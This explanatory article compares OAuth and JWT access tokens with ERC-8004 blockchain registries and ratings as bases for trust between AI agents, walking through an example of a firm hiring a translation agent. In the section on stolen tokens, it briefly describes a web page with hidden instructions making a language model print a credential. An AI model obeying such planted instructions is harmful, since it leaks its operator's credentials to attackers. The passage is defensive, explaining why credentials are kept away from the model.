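# Blockchain records and reputation systems for trust between AI agents, compared with OAuth and JWT

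## What does an AI agent need to know before trusting another?

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to pursue a task by calling tools, online services or other agents. People and companies already use agents to book travel, compare prices and pay for things, and some of these agents now deal with agents that belong to others, often strangers. Two kinds of technology are offered as a basis for trust between such agents. One is the signed access token, which websites and apps have used for more than a decade. The other is a public register on a blockchain (a ledger shared by many computers), where anyone can look up an agent and its ratings from earlier customers.

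For example, a firm that makes gas boilers might want a manual translated from German into English. The firm runs a purchasing agent with a small budget, which makes it the agent's operator, the person or organisation that runs an agent and answers for it. The purchasing agent finds a translation agent online that offers to do the job for $20. Nobody at the firm has dealt with the translation agent. The boiler is not yet on sale, and the manual contains safety warnings, so a leaked manual or a bad translation could cost the firm far more than $20.

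Andrew Shikiar heads the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that writes standards for secure login. In the World Economic Forum's *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (2026), he says it is still an open question who or what is at the other end of a transaction, and how anyone could confirm it. Before it pays, the purchasing agent needs to know whether the translation agent is who it says it is, who answers for it, what it is allowed to do, and whether it will do the work well.

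### Four separate questions

Anyone can copy the name and sales text of a respected translation service, so the purchasing agent first has to check that it has reached the real one, which is called authentication. Specialists do not fully agree on what exactly is being authenticated. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, reports on a meeting of the Internet Engineering Task Force, the body that publishes the internet's technical standards, where participants discussed how loosely the field has treated the difference between a piece of software and one running copy of it. For example, a translation agent might create a subagent on the spot and give it half the manual, and it is not obvious what the firm then needs to know about the subagent. Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, identify a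 deployed agent by its model version, tools, credentials, operating environment and accountable owner, among other things, at a given time. By that definition, an agent that keeps its name but changes its model has to be assessed as a different agent.

A firm also needs to know who answers for the agent. If the manual leaks, the firm wants a person or company it can complain to or sue, since software cannot pay damages. Flanagan calls liability perhaps the most compelling reason to identify an agent, and gives the example of an agent that books a trip and exceeds its user's budget. Credentials alone do not identify who is responsible. In *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025), a whitepaper for the OpenID Foundation, a standards body for online identity, South gives an example from the Model Context Protocol, a common way of connecting agents to tools. The protocol used a registration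 method that lets any program sign itself up with a server and obtain credentials. South points out that this public sign-up creates clients with no link to a real developer or organisation.

Authorization means deciding what an authenticated party may do. The translation agent needs to read the manual but not the firm's other files, and the firm may not want it to pass the text on. The translation agent also has reason to check whether the purchasing agent may commit the firm to spending $20. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that agents carry proof of who authorized them and use non-transferable credentials with a defined scope and time limit.

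The evidence for whether the translation will be good comes mostly from the past. Reputation is information about past conduct that people use to predict future conduct. *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment* (2026) separates this question from ordinary computer security, which is about whether an attacker has compromised an agent. Research on trust between programs is about whether an uncompromised agent is competent and worth relying on, since an honest, well-protected translation agent can still translate poorly.

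*Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) distinguishes reputation, a public and checkable history of reliability, from trust, a private threshold that the party handing out the work sets for each job. Two buyers can therefore look at the same record and reasonably decide differently. A translation agent with a good record on restaurant menus could fall short of the threshold for a boiler manual but still be a good choice for a customer with a menu to translate.

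### Why one proof does not cover the rest

Even if the translation agent proves that it belongs to a registered company in Hamburg, it may still translate "close the valve" as "open the valve". An anonymous agent may translate well and then sell the text to a competitor, leaving the firm with nobody to pursue. Flanagan similarly argues that knowing which software is making a request helps very little in deciding whether to allow it, and that a service can verify an agent's authority without learning who granted it.

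Hsu and colleagues describe the case of a bank's agent that sorts out payments that have gone wrong. The payments platform can tell from the agent's credential which deployment is calling and what the bank has authorized it to do. They argue that identity can't establish whether the agent does this work reliably, which requires tests of that particular deployment. When the vendor ships a new model version, the earlier test results no longer count as evidence of reliability and the deployment needs retesting, even if the agent's owner and duties stay the same.

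A good record doesn't settle the other questions either. Ratings attach to a name or an account, so anyone who takes control of the account also gets its ratings. The purchasing agent could find good ratings from a hundred customers on an account that a thief now controls.

An operator with a reputation to protect has a reason to take care, and *Intelligent AI Delegation* argues that a damaged reputation would limit an agent's future earnings. These incentives give some reason to expect good work but don't guarantee it, and they depend on how reliable the reputation system is.

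More checking is not always better, because it can expose private information. Flanagan worries about what people reveal when services can link their agents' activities. Her example is a traveller whose agent looks for a flight that suits a medical condition, stays under a certain price and arrives in time for a job interview that the current employer must not find out about. No single company in that transaction needs all of this information. The boiler firm has a milder version of the same problem, since the more it explains about the job, the more the translation agent learns about a product that is still secret.

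### Keys, hashes and signatures

The purchasing agent receives messages over a network where anyone can use any name. It cannot look at a passport or a shopfront, so it relies on cryptography to check who sent a message.

The basic tool is a pair of keys, two very large, mathematically linked numbers. The owner keeps the private key secret and gives the public key to everyone. No known computer could work out the private key from the public one in a practical amount of time. The owner uses the private key to put a digital signature on a message, and anyone with the public key can check it.

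Signatures usually rely on a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length that serves as a fingerprint. A widely used one, SHA-256, always gives 64 characters. Its hash of "1" begins 6b86b273 and its hash of "2" begins d4735e3a, which have nothing visibly in common although the inputs are neighbours. If the firm stores the hash of its manual and later receives a copy, it can hash the copy and compare the two results. Changing a single comma would give a different hash. Nobody can recover the manual from its hash.

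A toy version with small numbers shows how a signature works. The purchasing agent wants to send the message "Pay $20". Let the hash be the last digit of the sum of the digits in the message, so that "Pay $20" gives 2. The agent's private key is 7, its public key is 3, and both sides know a further number, 33. To sign, the agent raises the hash to the power of its private key, divides by 33 and keeps the remainder:

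2⁷ = 128, and 128 leaves a remainder of 29.

It sends "Pay $20" together with the signature 29. The translation agent raises 29 to the power of the public key and again keeps the remainder after dividing by 33:

29³ = 24,389, and 24,389 leaves a remainder of 2.

It also hashes the message it received and gets 2. The two values match, so whoever signed "Pay $20" had the private key. If somebody had changed the amount to $90 on the way, the hash would have been 9 and would not have matched the signature.

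The toy scheme is easy to break. "Pay $200" also hashes to 2, so a cheat could add a zero and the signature would still be valid. A proper hash function makes it infeasible to find a second message with the same hash. Anyone who notices that 33 is 3 times 11 can also work out the private key, so real keys of this type use numbers hundreds of digits long. Ethereum, the blockchain that matters most here, uses different arithmetic, but the owner still signs with a private key and others can still check the signature.

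A valid signature proves that someone with the private key signed exactly this message, but it does not identify the signer. A thief with a copy of the key can sign just as well as the owner. The recipient therefore needs a reason to believe that the key belongs to a particular party. On the web, an organization that browsers already trust usually provides this by signing a certificate that ties a website's name to its public key. Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, note that this arrangement authenticates "domains, not conduct".

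Access tokens also depend on a trusted issuer. OAuth is a standard by which a server grants software limited access to a resource, often on a user's behalf. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) replaced version 1.0 in October 2012. A JWT, or JSON Web Token, is a short signed statement about a party, which a recipient can check with the issuer's public key. *JSON Web Token (JWT)* (Jones, Bradley and Sakimura, 2015) defined the format in May 2015. Systems that accept the same issuer form a trust domain. The boiler firm's own systems probably form one, and the translation agent is outside it.

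### Blockchains, addresses and gas

A blockchain is a ledger that many computers keep copies of, so it needs no single issuer or record-keeper. The computers add entries in batches called blocks, and each block contains the hash of the block before it. If someone alters an old entry, for example by changing a customer's rating from one star to five, that block's hash no longer matches the one stored in the next block, and the other computers reject the altered copy. In practice, people can add entries but cannot remove them. The computers also need a rule for who adds the next block. On Ethereum, only computers whose owners have locked up money as a guarantee can add blocks, and the owners can lose some of that money if they cheat.

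Ethereum is permissionless, which means that anyone can use it without approval. A user needs only a key pair. The public key determines the address, which identifies the user's account on the blockchain. According to the page *Ethereum accounts* in Ethereum's documentation, the address is the last 20 bytes of the public key's hash with "0x" in front, for example 0x5e97870f263700f46aa00d967821199b9bc5a120. Whoever holds the private key controls the account, and no central authority can restore access if the key is lost.

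Some accounts, called smart contracts, have no private key and are controlled by programs stored on the blockchain, which all its computers run in the same way. The boiler firm could send $20 to a contract that releases the money to the translation agent once the firm confirms delivery. The contract could not read the manual and judge the translation, because it can access only what is on the blockchain (on-chain). The manual would stay elsewhere (off-chain), with at most its hash in the ledger.

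Writing to a blockchain requires a fee because so many computers have to process every entry. On Ethereum, the fee is the amount of computation an operation takes, measured in units called gas, multiplied by a price per unit. Users pay it in ether, Ethereum's currency, even if the operation fails. A plain transfer uses 21,000 units of gas, which would cost about six cents at a price of one billionth of an ether per unit and $3,000 per ether. Prices vary widely and more complicated operations use more gas, so a fee that is trivial next to a $20 job on one day may not be on another.

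*ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) describes an Ethereum standard for public registries of agents' identities, customer feedback and independent checks of their work. The standard was proposed on 13 August 2025 and went live on Ethereum on 29 January 2026. Its stated purpose is to let agents find and choose one another across organisations without any prior trust, which closely matches the boiler firm's problem. De Rossi and colleagues want checks to be stronger when more is at risk, as in a medical diagnosis compared with a pizza order. They leave payment to other protocols such as x402, which lets software pay for web requests, usually in a digital dollar on a blockchain.

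Creating an ordinary Ethereum account is free, according to the same documentation page, which gives dishonest parties two well-known options. In a Sybil attack, one party poses as many to gain influence. For example, the translation agent's operator could set up fifty addresses and use them to praise the agent's work. Whitewashing is dropping an identity with a bad record and starting again under a new one. An agent that botched the boiler manual could return the next day with a new address and no history.

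## How do OAuth and JWT identify an agent, and where do they stop?

OAuth grants access. When a user lets a travel app read their calendar, the calendar service gives the app an access token, which the app sends with each request. The token doesn't have to tell the app who the user is. OpenID Connect, a standard the OpenID Foundation published in 2014, adds login to OAuth by giving the app a second token, the ID token, which identifies the person who logged in. JWT is a token format, not an alternative to OAuth, and a server can use it for either token or for something unrelated.

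Confusing access tokens with ID tokens creates security holes. Suppose a shopping site logs people in if they present any valid access token for their social network account. A malicious quiz app could collect such tokens from its own users and use them to log in to the shopping site as those people. The tokens are genuine, but the social network issued them so that the quiz app could read profiles, and they don't prove that the user is at the shopping site. An ID token contains the name of the one app it is for, so the shopping site can reject one issued for the quiz app.

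An access token shows that an issuer granted some access. What else it shows about the agent depends on the information the issuer included.

### What a token contains

Suppose employee 4821 of the boiler firm asks the purchasing agent to get the manual translated. The agent first has to fetch the manual from the firm's document store, which requires an access token issued by the firm's authorization server. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), recommends a long-established OAuth procedure. The employee logs in through a browser and approves the request. The server sends the agent a one-time code, and the agent proves its own identity to the server and exchanges the code for a token. The agent never sees the employee's password.

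The token's contents could look like this:

```json
{
  "iss": "https://login.boilerfirm.example",
  "sub": "employee-4821",
  "client_id": "purchasing-agent",
  "aud": "https://documents.boilerfirm.example",
  "scope": "manuals:read",
  "exp": 1796472300,
  "act": { "sub": "purchasing-agent" }
}
```

Each entry is a claim. The issuer (`iss`) is the firm's authorization server, and the subject (`sub`) is the employee whose authority the agent is using. The client (`client_id`) is the software that received the token, the audience (`aud`) is the system that should accept it, and the scope is what the agent may do there. The expiry time (`exp`) is in seconds since the start of 1970, here 12:05 UTC on 5 December 2026. The actor claim (`act`), defined in RFC 8693, an IETF standard from 2020, identifies who is acting for the subject. Here it only repeats the client, but it is useful when a second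 agent is involved. Real access tokens also contain their time of issue and a unique ID.

The server adds a short header naming the signature algorithm and signs the header and claims with its private key. It doesn't encrypt the claims, so anyone who gets the token can read them. Some servers avoid this by issuing a random string instead of a JWT. The recipient then has to make an extra call to the issuer to find out what the string stands for.

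When the purchasing agent asks for the manual, the document store goes through these checks:

1. It looks for the issuer on its own list of trusted issuers and rejects the token if the issuer isn't there.
2. It checks the signature with the issuer's public key. It should accept only the algorithms it expects, because some early JWT software accepted tokens whose header gave the algorithm as "none", which let attackers write any claims they liked.
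3. It compares the audience with its own address. A token for the firm's email server has a valid signature from the same issuer, but the document store must still refuse it.
4. It compares the expiry time with the clock, usually with a little leeway for clocks that disagree.
5. It checks that the scope covers the request. This token allows the agent to read manuals but not to delete them.
6. It applies its own rules to the subject and the actor. Employee 4821 may have no right to see this particular manual, or the firm may keep some files away from agents even when the employee can open them.

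If the translation agent ran the same checks on the same token, the first would fail because the boiler firm's server is not on the agent's list.

### Handing part of the job to a second agent

Suppose the purchasing agent asks a glossary agent, which the firm also runs, to pick out the technical terms in the safety chapter. If the purchasing agent passed on its own token, the glossary agent could read every manual that the employee can read, and the document store's log would show the purchasing agent as the reader. Kasselman and colleagues advise against forwarding tokens this way.

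RFC 8693 provides token exchange instead. The purchasing agent gets a token addressed to the glossary agent and sends it with the request. The glossary agent can't use that token at the document store, because the audience is wrong. It takes the token to the firm's authorization server, proves its own identity there and asks for a new token for the document store. If the firm's rules allow it, the server issues one in which these claims are different from those in the first example:

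```json
{
  "client_id": "glossary-agent",
  "scope": "manuals:read:safety-chapter",
  "act": {
    "sub": "glossary-agent",
    "act": { "sub": "purchasing-agent" }
  }
}
```

The subject is still employee 4821. The glossary agent is now the current actor, and the purchasing agent, the previous actor, is nested inside the glossary agent's entry. The document store can record that the glossary agent read the chapter at the purchasing agent's request, on behalf of the employee. Under RFC 8693, however, the store considers only the subject and the current actor when deciding whether to allow access. Earlier actors are listed only for information.

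The new token can also have a narrower scope than the old one, but only if the firm has set up its server to do this, because the standard leaves it to the server's policy. South compares this method with two token formats, Macaroons and Biscuits, that let the holder make a more restricted copy without contacting the issuer. An agent could add "safety chapter only" to a copy of its own token and hand that over. But the issuer has no record of these copies, so they are harder to cancel.

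### Stolen tokens

An ordinary access token is a bearer token, so anyone who holds it can use it. Kasselman and colleagues describe an attacker who finds a token in a log file or crash report and uses it to start a new transaction for a larger amount. Agents can also leak tokens in a way that older software couldn't, because a language model may repeat anything in its input. A web page with hidden instructions could get the model to print a token. Kasselman and colleagues therefore say that the model must never have access to credentials. The ordinary code around the model can attach the token to the outgoing request instead.

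The simplest protection is a short lifetime. A thief who steals a five-minute token after four minutes has one minute to use it. A short lifetime protects less with agents, since an agent that makes ten requests per second can make 3,000 in five minutes. South suggests also limiting the number of operations, so that a token might be good for only 20 requests, however fast they are made.

Another protection is to make the sender prove that it holds a key. The IETF standardised a method for this, DPoP (demonstrating proof of possession), in 2023. The agent creates a key pair and shows the public key to the authorization server, which writes a hash of that key into the token. With every request, the agent signs an extra JWT containing the web address, the type of request, the time, a unique number and a hash of the access token. The document store checks that the signature fits the key whose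 hash is in the token. A thief who has only the access token can't produce that signature. If a thief copies a whole request, it won't work at another address, and the store can refuse a repeat of it because it has already seen the unique number.

DPoP shows that the sender is the one who got the token, but not which program the sender is. The IETF's WIMSE (Workload Identity in Multi-System Environments) working group is working on that problem. In its design, an agent has an identity token that ties its name to a public key, and it signs a proof token for each request. The proof token contains the intended recipient, an expiry time, a unique number and a hash of the identity token. It travels with the message, so it isn't lost when a proxy ends one encrypted connection and opens another. According to IETF minutes, the identity token draft was still unfinished in July 2026, and the hope was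 to complete it before the November meeting.

None of this helps much if an attacker controls the agent, because the agent will sign whatever the attacker wants. Special hardware can stop the attacker from copying the key, but not from using it while they control the agent.

Transaction tokens limit the damage a stolen token can do within a company. The translation company might use one internal service to store the file, another to translate it and a third to take the $20. If each passes the customer's access token to the next, a thief has more places to steal it from. The first service can instead swap it for a token that covers only this transaction and contains the amount and a unique transaction number. A thief can't use that token to charge $2,000 or start another job. *OAuth Identity Chaining, Transaction Tokens & HITL* (DeCock, 2026) explains that a transaction token stays within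 a single trust domain and shouldn't leave the company, since it can reveal how the company's systems work.

The last protection is to cancel the token. This is difficult with a JWT because the recipient can check it without contacting the issuer. If the boiler firm shuts down its purchasing agent at 12:01, the document store may keep accepting the agent's token until 12:05. The OpenID Foundation's Continuous Access Evaluation Profile (CAEP) lets the issuer alert the systems that accept its tokens. DeCock counts eight types of event in the specification, including a cancelled session and a changed credential. The foundation's members were due to vote between 26 September and 10 October 2026 on a further document that narrows implementers' choices so that different companies' products work together.

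Kasselman and colleagues require a system that receives such an alert to stop accepting the token without undue delay. The system has to subscribe to the alerts first. A firm can set that up for its own document store, but a translation company that does one $20 job for the firm probably won't subscribe.

### Existing standards, put together

In their July 2026 draft, Kasselman and colleagues at Okta, Amazon Web Services, OpenAI, Zscaler, Ping Identity and Defakto Security treat an agent as a workload, meaning a running program that needs its own identity. They define no new protocol, arguing that the methods cloud companies already use for workloads also suit agents.

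In this scheme, each agent has exactly one identifier, which can look like a web address. The purchasing agent's could be `spiffe://boilerfirm.example/agents/purchasing`. The `spiffe://` prefix comes from SPIFFE, a widely used system for identifying programs inside company networks. The platform that runs the agent checks the agent's software and machine, then issues a short-lived credential that ties the identifier to a key. The agent uses the credential to authenticate and to obtain OAuth tokens, and the operator keeps tamper-evident logs of the access the agent was given.

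Many agents ask "Are you sure?" before an important step, but the service receiving the request can't tell whether anybody answered. Under the draft, such a prompt counts as authorization only if it leads to a decision by the authorization server. DeCock describes a separate, early proposal that would let the service itself demand approval. If an agent tries to wire $5,000, for example, the bank returns a signed description of the transfer. The user approves that description at the authorization server, which issues a token for this transfer alone. The agent can't show the user a smaller sum, because changing the description would invalidate the bank's signature.

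IDPro's *Assembly Required*, written by people behind the draft, argues that the standards already exist and that the field has an "assembly gap". Others are writing new protocols anyway. DeCock cites a count of more than 70 individual drafts aimed at the OAuth working group alone. *Do We Need New Protocols, or Better Architecture?* (Flanagan, 2026), written after the November meeting, identifies two unrelated proposals both called AAuth. One, by OAuth 2.0 editor Dick Hardt, now feeds into work at the OpenID Foundation. The other, by Jonathan Rosenberg and Pat White, would extend OAuth. The WIMSE group had adopted the draft by Kasselman and colleagues by September and continues it as AIMS (Agent Identity Management System). Adoption means that the group is working on the text, which can still change a great deal before it becomes final.

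The widely used Model Context Protocol uses OAuth for authorization. South recalls that the first version had no authentication. The version of 25 November 2025 leaves authorization optional, but an operator that uses it over the web must follow OAuth rules. The agent must state which tool server it wants a token for. The tool server must reject tokens issued for anyone else, and it must not pass the agent's token on to the services behind it. These rules cover only the connection between the agent and the tool server. If the tool server needs data from, say, a company's sales database, it has to get access separately, and South found in October 2025 that developers often built their own solutions for this.

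### Agents that look like their users

South judged in 2025 that OAuth works well for agents inside a single trust domain. Outside that setting, he identified several problems.

One limit is that many agents act as the user. An agent that controls a web browser may use a site in an employee's own session. The site's log then shows only the employee, so if someone orders the wrong part, nobody can tell from the log whether it was a person or a program. Where a site offers an interface for programs, a token with both a subject and an actor solves this. For agents that use ordinary web pages, South points to a proposal called Web Bot Auth, in which the agent adds a signature to each web request. The signature shows which company's platform the agent runs on, but not what the user has allowed it to do.

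OAuth is harder to apply to agents that work for several people at once, because it assumes that software acts for one user at a time. South gives the example of a chief financial officer whose agent answers questions in a group chat. The agent has the officer's access to salary data and could reveal salaries to everyone in the chat. South found no popular protocol for an agent that serves a group.

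The IETF hasn't settled what an agent's identity should be either. In June 2026, participants at an OAuth meeting asked whether WIMSE identities would be enough for agents, according to the minutes (IETF, 2026). Flanagan reports that in November it was still under discussion whether an identity should refer to the software or to a running copy of it.

### Long chains of agents

Delegation also becomes difficult to check as the chain grows. If the glossary agent delegates to another agent, which delegates to a fourth, South wants the system at the end to be able to verify every step back to the employee. The nested actor claims don't allow that, because they contain the issuer's account of who was involved and the agents in the chain haven't signed it. If the issuer makes a mistake or is compromised, the document store can't detect it.

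*Chain Delegation for OAuth 2.0 Access Tokens*, by Liu, Zhu and colleagues at Alibaba, Cisco and Okta, proposes a new claim that holds a cryptographically verifiable record of each delegation. The proposal is meant to prevent any agent in the chain from gaining more access than the one before it. It was submitted in March 2026 as an individual draft, which anyone may do. The draft had no formal standing, and that version expired in September.

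Revoking access along a chain of agents is also unsolved. If the employee withdraws the purchasing agent's permission, South sees no clear way to pass the withdrawal on immediately to agents further down the chain that hold offline copies such as Macaroons.

### Access across organisations

The boiler firm's main problem is that the translation agent belongs to someone else. South gives the example of a financial adviser agent that collects a client's data from a bank, an investment platform and a credit agency. The three have separate login systems, so the agent has to prove to each of them that the client has given permission.

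The main reply is identity chaining, which Schwenkschuster, Kasselman and colleagues (2026), in *OAuth Identity and Authorization Chaining Across Domains*, build from existing OAuth parts. For the boiler firm, it would work as follows:

1. The purchasing agent finds out which authorization server protects the translation agent.
2. It takes its token to the boiler firm's own server and swaps it for a grant, a JWT addressed to the translation company's server. In the authors' example, the grant is valid for 60 seconds.
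3. It presents the grant to the translation company's server, which checks the boiler firm's signature.
4. That server issues an access token of its own, and the purchasing agent uses it to send the job to the translation agent.

The boiler firm's server can change the claims before sending them, for example by replacing the employee number with a department name. It can't leave out the subject altogether, because the translation company's server has to refuse a grant if it can't identify the subject. Addressing each grant to a single server is also recommended, so that the translation company can't use it at a third company.

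This is the most mature of the replies. The IETF's steering group approved it in the summer of 2026, and by late August it was waiting for final editing and publication. IETF records mention many implementations, including one in version 26.5 of Keycloak, an open-source login server.

The difficulty is in step 3, where the translation company's server can check the boiler firm's signature only if it already trusts the firm's public key. Schwenkschuster and colleagues assume that the two sides have set up this trust beforehand. That is reasonable for a bank and its regular suppliers, but it doesn't help two companies whose agents have just found each other.

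Several other proposals try to reduce the preparation. Client metadata documents deal with the anonymous sign-up that South criticised in the Model Context Protocol. The agent's identifier becomes a web address, where the operator publishes a description of the software for the server to fetch. This ties the agent to whoever controls the address, although a fraudster can buy a new one for a few dollars. The protocol's November 2025 version recommends this method and makes the old sign-up optional. The IETF's OAuth group was still discussing the draft in July 2026 (IETF, 2026), but FusionAuth, a commercial login server, already supports it.

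*Workload Authorization Grant* (Campbell, 2026), a draft with co-authors from Anthropic and OpenAI, relies on the platforms that host agents to vouch for them. The translation company would set up its server once to trust a platform, and the platform would sign a statement for each of its agents. The server could then accept agents it had not seen before. Trusting a few large platforms takes much less work than registering thousands of agents. The method covers only agents that act on their own behalf, and the draft has no formal standing in the IETF.

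Federation comes closest to a solution for companies that have never dealt with each other. In OpenID Federation, one of the options South lists, an authority that both sides trust signs statements about its members, or about other bodies that vouch for their own members. If a trade association of translators did this, the boiler firm could follow the signatures from the translation company up to the association. KYAPay, another proposal South describes, puts checked identity details and payment information in one JWT, so that an agent can sign up with a new service and pay in a single step. In both cases somebody still has to do the checking, and the two companies have to agree on whom to trust for that.

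The November meeting didn't choose among these approaches. The OAuth group had held a series of extra meetings in September and October. Flanagan (2026), in *OAuth Is Asking What Authorization Needs to Become*, describes the group as examining whether old assumptions still hold when software acts with less human involvement. In a charter text on the group's mailing list (IETF archive), the planned work includes agents that act for users across several organisations.

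### What no token states

Suppose the two companies do share a trade association. The translation agent presents a token that has a valid signature, names the right audience and expires in four minutes, and the agent proves that it holds the matching key. The boiler firm now knows which company runs the agent and what the agent may do. But the token doesn't show whether the agent translates well, since it would be the same even if the agent had mistranslated its last hundred manuals.

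South writes that an ordinary program's identity confirms what it is, but that an agent's behaviour matters too. He proposes adding the agent's model, version and capabilities to its identity. Those details would help a firm judge the risk, but they describe the software, not the work it has done. The check that Kasselman and colleagues want before a platform issues a credential covers the condition of the software and its machine at that moment. CAEP alerts come closer to a record of an agent's work, since they can report that something has gone wrong. However, they go only to subscribers, who use them to cut off access, and a new customer can't look through past alerts.

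The JWT format lets anyone define a new claim, so the translation company's server could add `"rating": 4.9` to every token it signs for its agent. The boiler firm would have little reason to believe it, because the company would be rating its own agent. The agent's earlier customers are the ones who know whether it wrote "close the valve" or "open the valve", and OAuth gives them no part in issuing the token.

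## How does a blockchain registry identify and rate an agent?

Unlike OAuth, ERC-8004 lets anyone who has used the translation agent write a rating into a public contract, and the translation company can't edit or remove it. Each blockchain is meant to have one shared set of the standard's three registries, for identities, ratings and independent checks. Quicknode's *Contract addresses + ABIs* (2026), documentation from a company that sells access to blockchains, lists the identity and rating registries at the same addresses on Ethereum, Base, BNB Chain and more than a dozen other chains. Anyone can deploy a separate copy, and at least one wallet developer has done so on Base.

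### Registering the agent

The translation company calls the identity registry's `register` function. The contract creates a token with the next free number, say 41207, and records the company's address as its owner. The token follows ERC-721, the Ethereum standard for one-of-a-kind tokens (NFTs), so any wallet or marketplace that can display an NFT can display the agent. The owner can authorise other addresses to manage the entry, for example if an outside firm runs the software. The owner can also transfer the token, and the ratings go with it, so people can buy and sell identities.

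The full identifier combines the agent's number with the chain and the registry's address, because each chain numbers its agents separately. If the company also registers on Base, its agent gets an unrelated number there. The company can list both numbers in its registration file, but Xiong and colleagues point out that such links are self-declared and unverified. A developer suggested calculating the number from the agent's web domain and address so that it would be the same on every chain. De Rossi and colleagues had avoided that design because an agent would need a new identity whenever its domain or address changed.

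The registry also stores a payout address, which is initially the owner's. To change it, the owner must provide a signature made with the new address's key, so it can't enter an address it doesn't control. The contract clears the payout address when the token is transferred, because customers might otherwise keep paying the previous owner.

Most of what a customer wants to know is in the registration file, which is off-chain. The token contains only a link to it. The translation agent's file could look like this, leaving out an image and a line that identifies the format:

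```json
{
  "name": "Hamburg Manual Translator",
  "description": "Translates technical manuals from German to English, $20 each.",
  "services": [
    {
      "name": "A2A",
      "endpoint": "https://translator.example/agent-card.json"
    }
  ],
  "x402Support": true,
  "registrations": [
    {
      "agentId": 41207,
      "agentRegistry": "eip155:1:0x8004A169FB4a3325136EB29fA0ceB6D2e539a432"
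    }
  ],
  "supportedTrust": ["reputation"]
}
```

The `services` list shows where to reach the agent. A2A (Agent2Agent) is a protocol, originally from Google, that agents use to exchange messages and tasks. The `registrations` entry points back to the token, and `eip155:1` stands for Ethereum. If a copycat registered token 41950 and linked it to the translation company's file, a careful buyer would notice that the file still lists 41207.

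The link can be an ordinary web address or an address on IPFS, a file-sharing network that derives a file's address from its hash. If the company edits a file on IPFS, the file gets a new address, so the company has to update the token, and the blockchain records the change. If the file is on the company's own website, the company can edit it at any time without leaving a trace on the blockchain, because the registry stores the link but not a hash of the contents.

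In the first draft, from August 2025, De Rossi and colleagues instead had each agent register a web domain, and a function looked up the agent for a given domain. Commenters on Ethereum Magicians, the forum where developers discuss proposed standards, soon pointed out that a contract can't browse the web, so it can't tell who owns a domain. Someone could register `translator.example` before the translation company did and lock the real owner out. One proposed fix was to have applicants submit a sealed claim first and reveal the domain later, which would stop people from copying a claim they had seen on its way to the blockchain. A critic replied that a squatter could still cheaply claim popular domains in advance, and suggested dropping the lookup and letting several agents claim the same domain.

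The later versions have no domain lookup, so nobody can block the translation company any more. However, fifty other agents can also use its name. An operator can optionally prove that it controls the domain named in its file, according to a summary of the standard by CryptoSlate, a cryptocurrency news site. To do this, the operator lists the agent's registration in a file on that domain.

### Finding and paying the agent

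The identity registry can't be searched for an agent that translates German manuals. Programs called indexers make this possible by reading every registration from the blockchain, fetching the linked files and building a searchable catalogue. The purchasing agent would probably query an indexer, since fetching tens of thousands of files itself would be slow. It then depends on the indexer to show all the relevant agents, although anyone who doubts a catalogue can build another from the same public data.

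Suppose the purchasing agent picks number 41207 and contacts the address in the file. ERC-8004 doesn't handle the payment. De Rossi and colleagues considered requiring proof of payment to leave a rating, but decided against it because some services are free, some customers pay off-chain or in bulk, and they didn't want to tie the standard to one payment system.

One option is x402, which the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase introduced in May 2025. It takes its name from status code 402, "Payment Required", which the designers of the web reserved in the 1990s and which hardly anyone used. A payment goes like this:

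1. The purchasing agent asks the translation agent's server for the translation. The server replies with code 402 and its terms: 20 USDC (a digital dollar issued by the company Circle), the blockchain to use and the address to pay.
2. The purchasing agent checks the terms against its budget. It can also check that the address is the payout address in the registry.
3. It signs a transfer order for exactly 20 USDC to that address. The order expires after a short time and contains a random number, so the server can't cash it twice.
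4. It repeats the request with the signed order attached.
5. The server checks the order, usually through an outside service called a facilitator. The facilitator submits the transfer to the blockchain and pays the gas.
6. The server returns the result along with the transaction's hash, which serves as a receipt.

The boiler firm needs no account with the translation company and doesn't have to give it a card number. But the firm can't dispute a completed x402 transfer as it could a card charge, and it gets its money back only if the seller chooses to refund it. In the simple version above, nothing holds the money back until the firm has read the translation.

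Step 2 also depends on whether the purchasing agent is allowed to spend the money, which the registry doesn't establish. In the same forum thread, the developers of OmniClaw, payment software for agents, reported that they had to handle this separately from checking the seller. Their software looks up the seller's identity and ratings through De Rossi and colleagues' registries. A separate program under a person's control then enforces spending limits and a list of approved recipients, and the agent can't bypass it.

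### Leaving a rating

Once the firm has checked the translation, its purchasing agent can call `giveFeedback` on the reputation registry. The function takes the rated agent's number, a value, the position of the decimal point, two optional tags, the service address used, a link to a longer report, and that report's hash. The contract takes the rater's address from the transaction, so nobody can submit a rating under an address without its key.

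The value can be a score or another measurement. ChaosChain's *ERC-8004 Trustless Agents Reference Implementation*, an independent version of the contracts written for the January 2026 specification, gives examples of both. A rating of 87 out of 100 has the value 87 with no decimals and the tag `starred`. An uptime of 99.77% has the value 9977 with two decimals, and a trading loss of 3.2% has the value −32 with one. In this version, a rating uses about 150,000 units of gas and a registration about 180,000, which come to 45 and 54 cents on Ethereum at the example prices used earlier. Paying 45 cents to rate a $20 translation might be acceptable, but few people would pay that to rate a web request that cost one cent. The fee is usually much lower on chains such as Base.

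The report is a file that the rater keeps off-chain. It repeats the agent, the rater, the time and the value, and it can add the task and a proof of payment, such as the hash from step 6. The proof can be misleading if someone else signs the payment. One developer described a company whose funds are held by a regulated custodian, which signs the payments with its own key. If the custodian also signs the ratings with that key, the company's history builds up under the key and does not carry over when the company switches custodians.

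Raters can withdraw a rating, but the contract only marks it as withdrawn and the original stays visible. Anyone can attach a reply to a rating. For example, the translation company could link to proof of a refund, or an indexer could label a rating as spam.

Storing data on a blockchain is expensive, so the designers split it among three places. Contract storage costs the most, but other contracts can read it. Events are cheaper log entries that programs outside the blockchain can read but contracts can't. Everything else stays in ordinary files. The table shows where each piece of data goes. For ratings, it follows Xiong and colleagues, who describe the contracts now in use.

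| Registry | In contract storage | Only in events | In off-chain files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Owner, link to the registration file, payout address, optional extra entries | Past owners and earlier links | Name, description, services, registrations on other chains |
| Reputation | Rater's address, value, decimals, two tags, whether the rater withdrew it | Service address, link to the report and its hash, links to replies | Time, task, tool, proof of payment |
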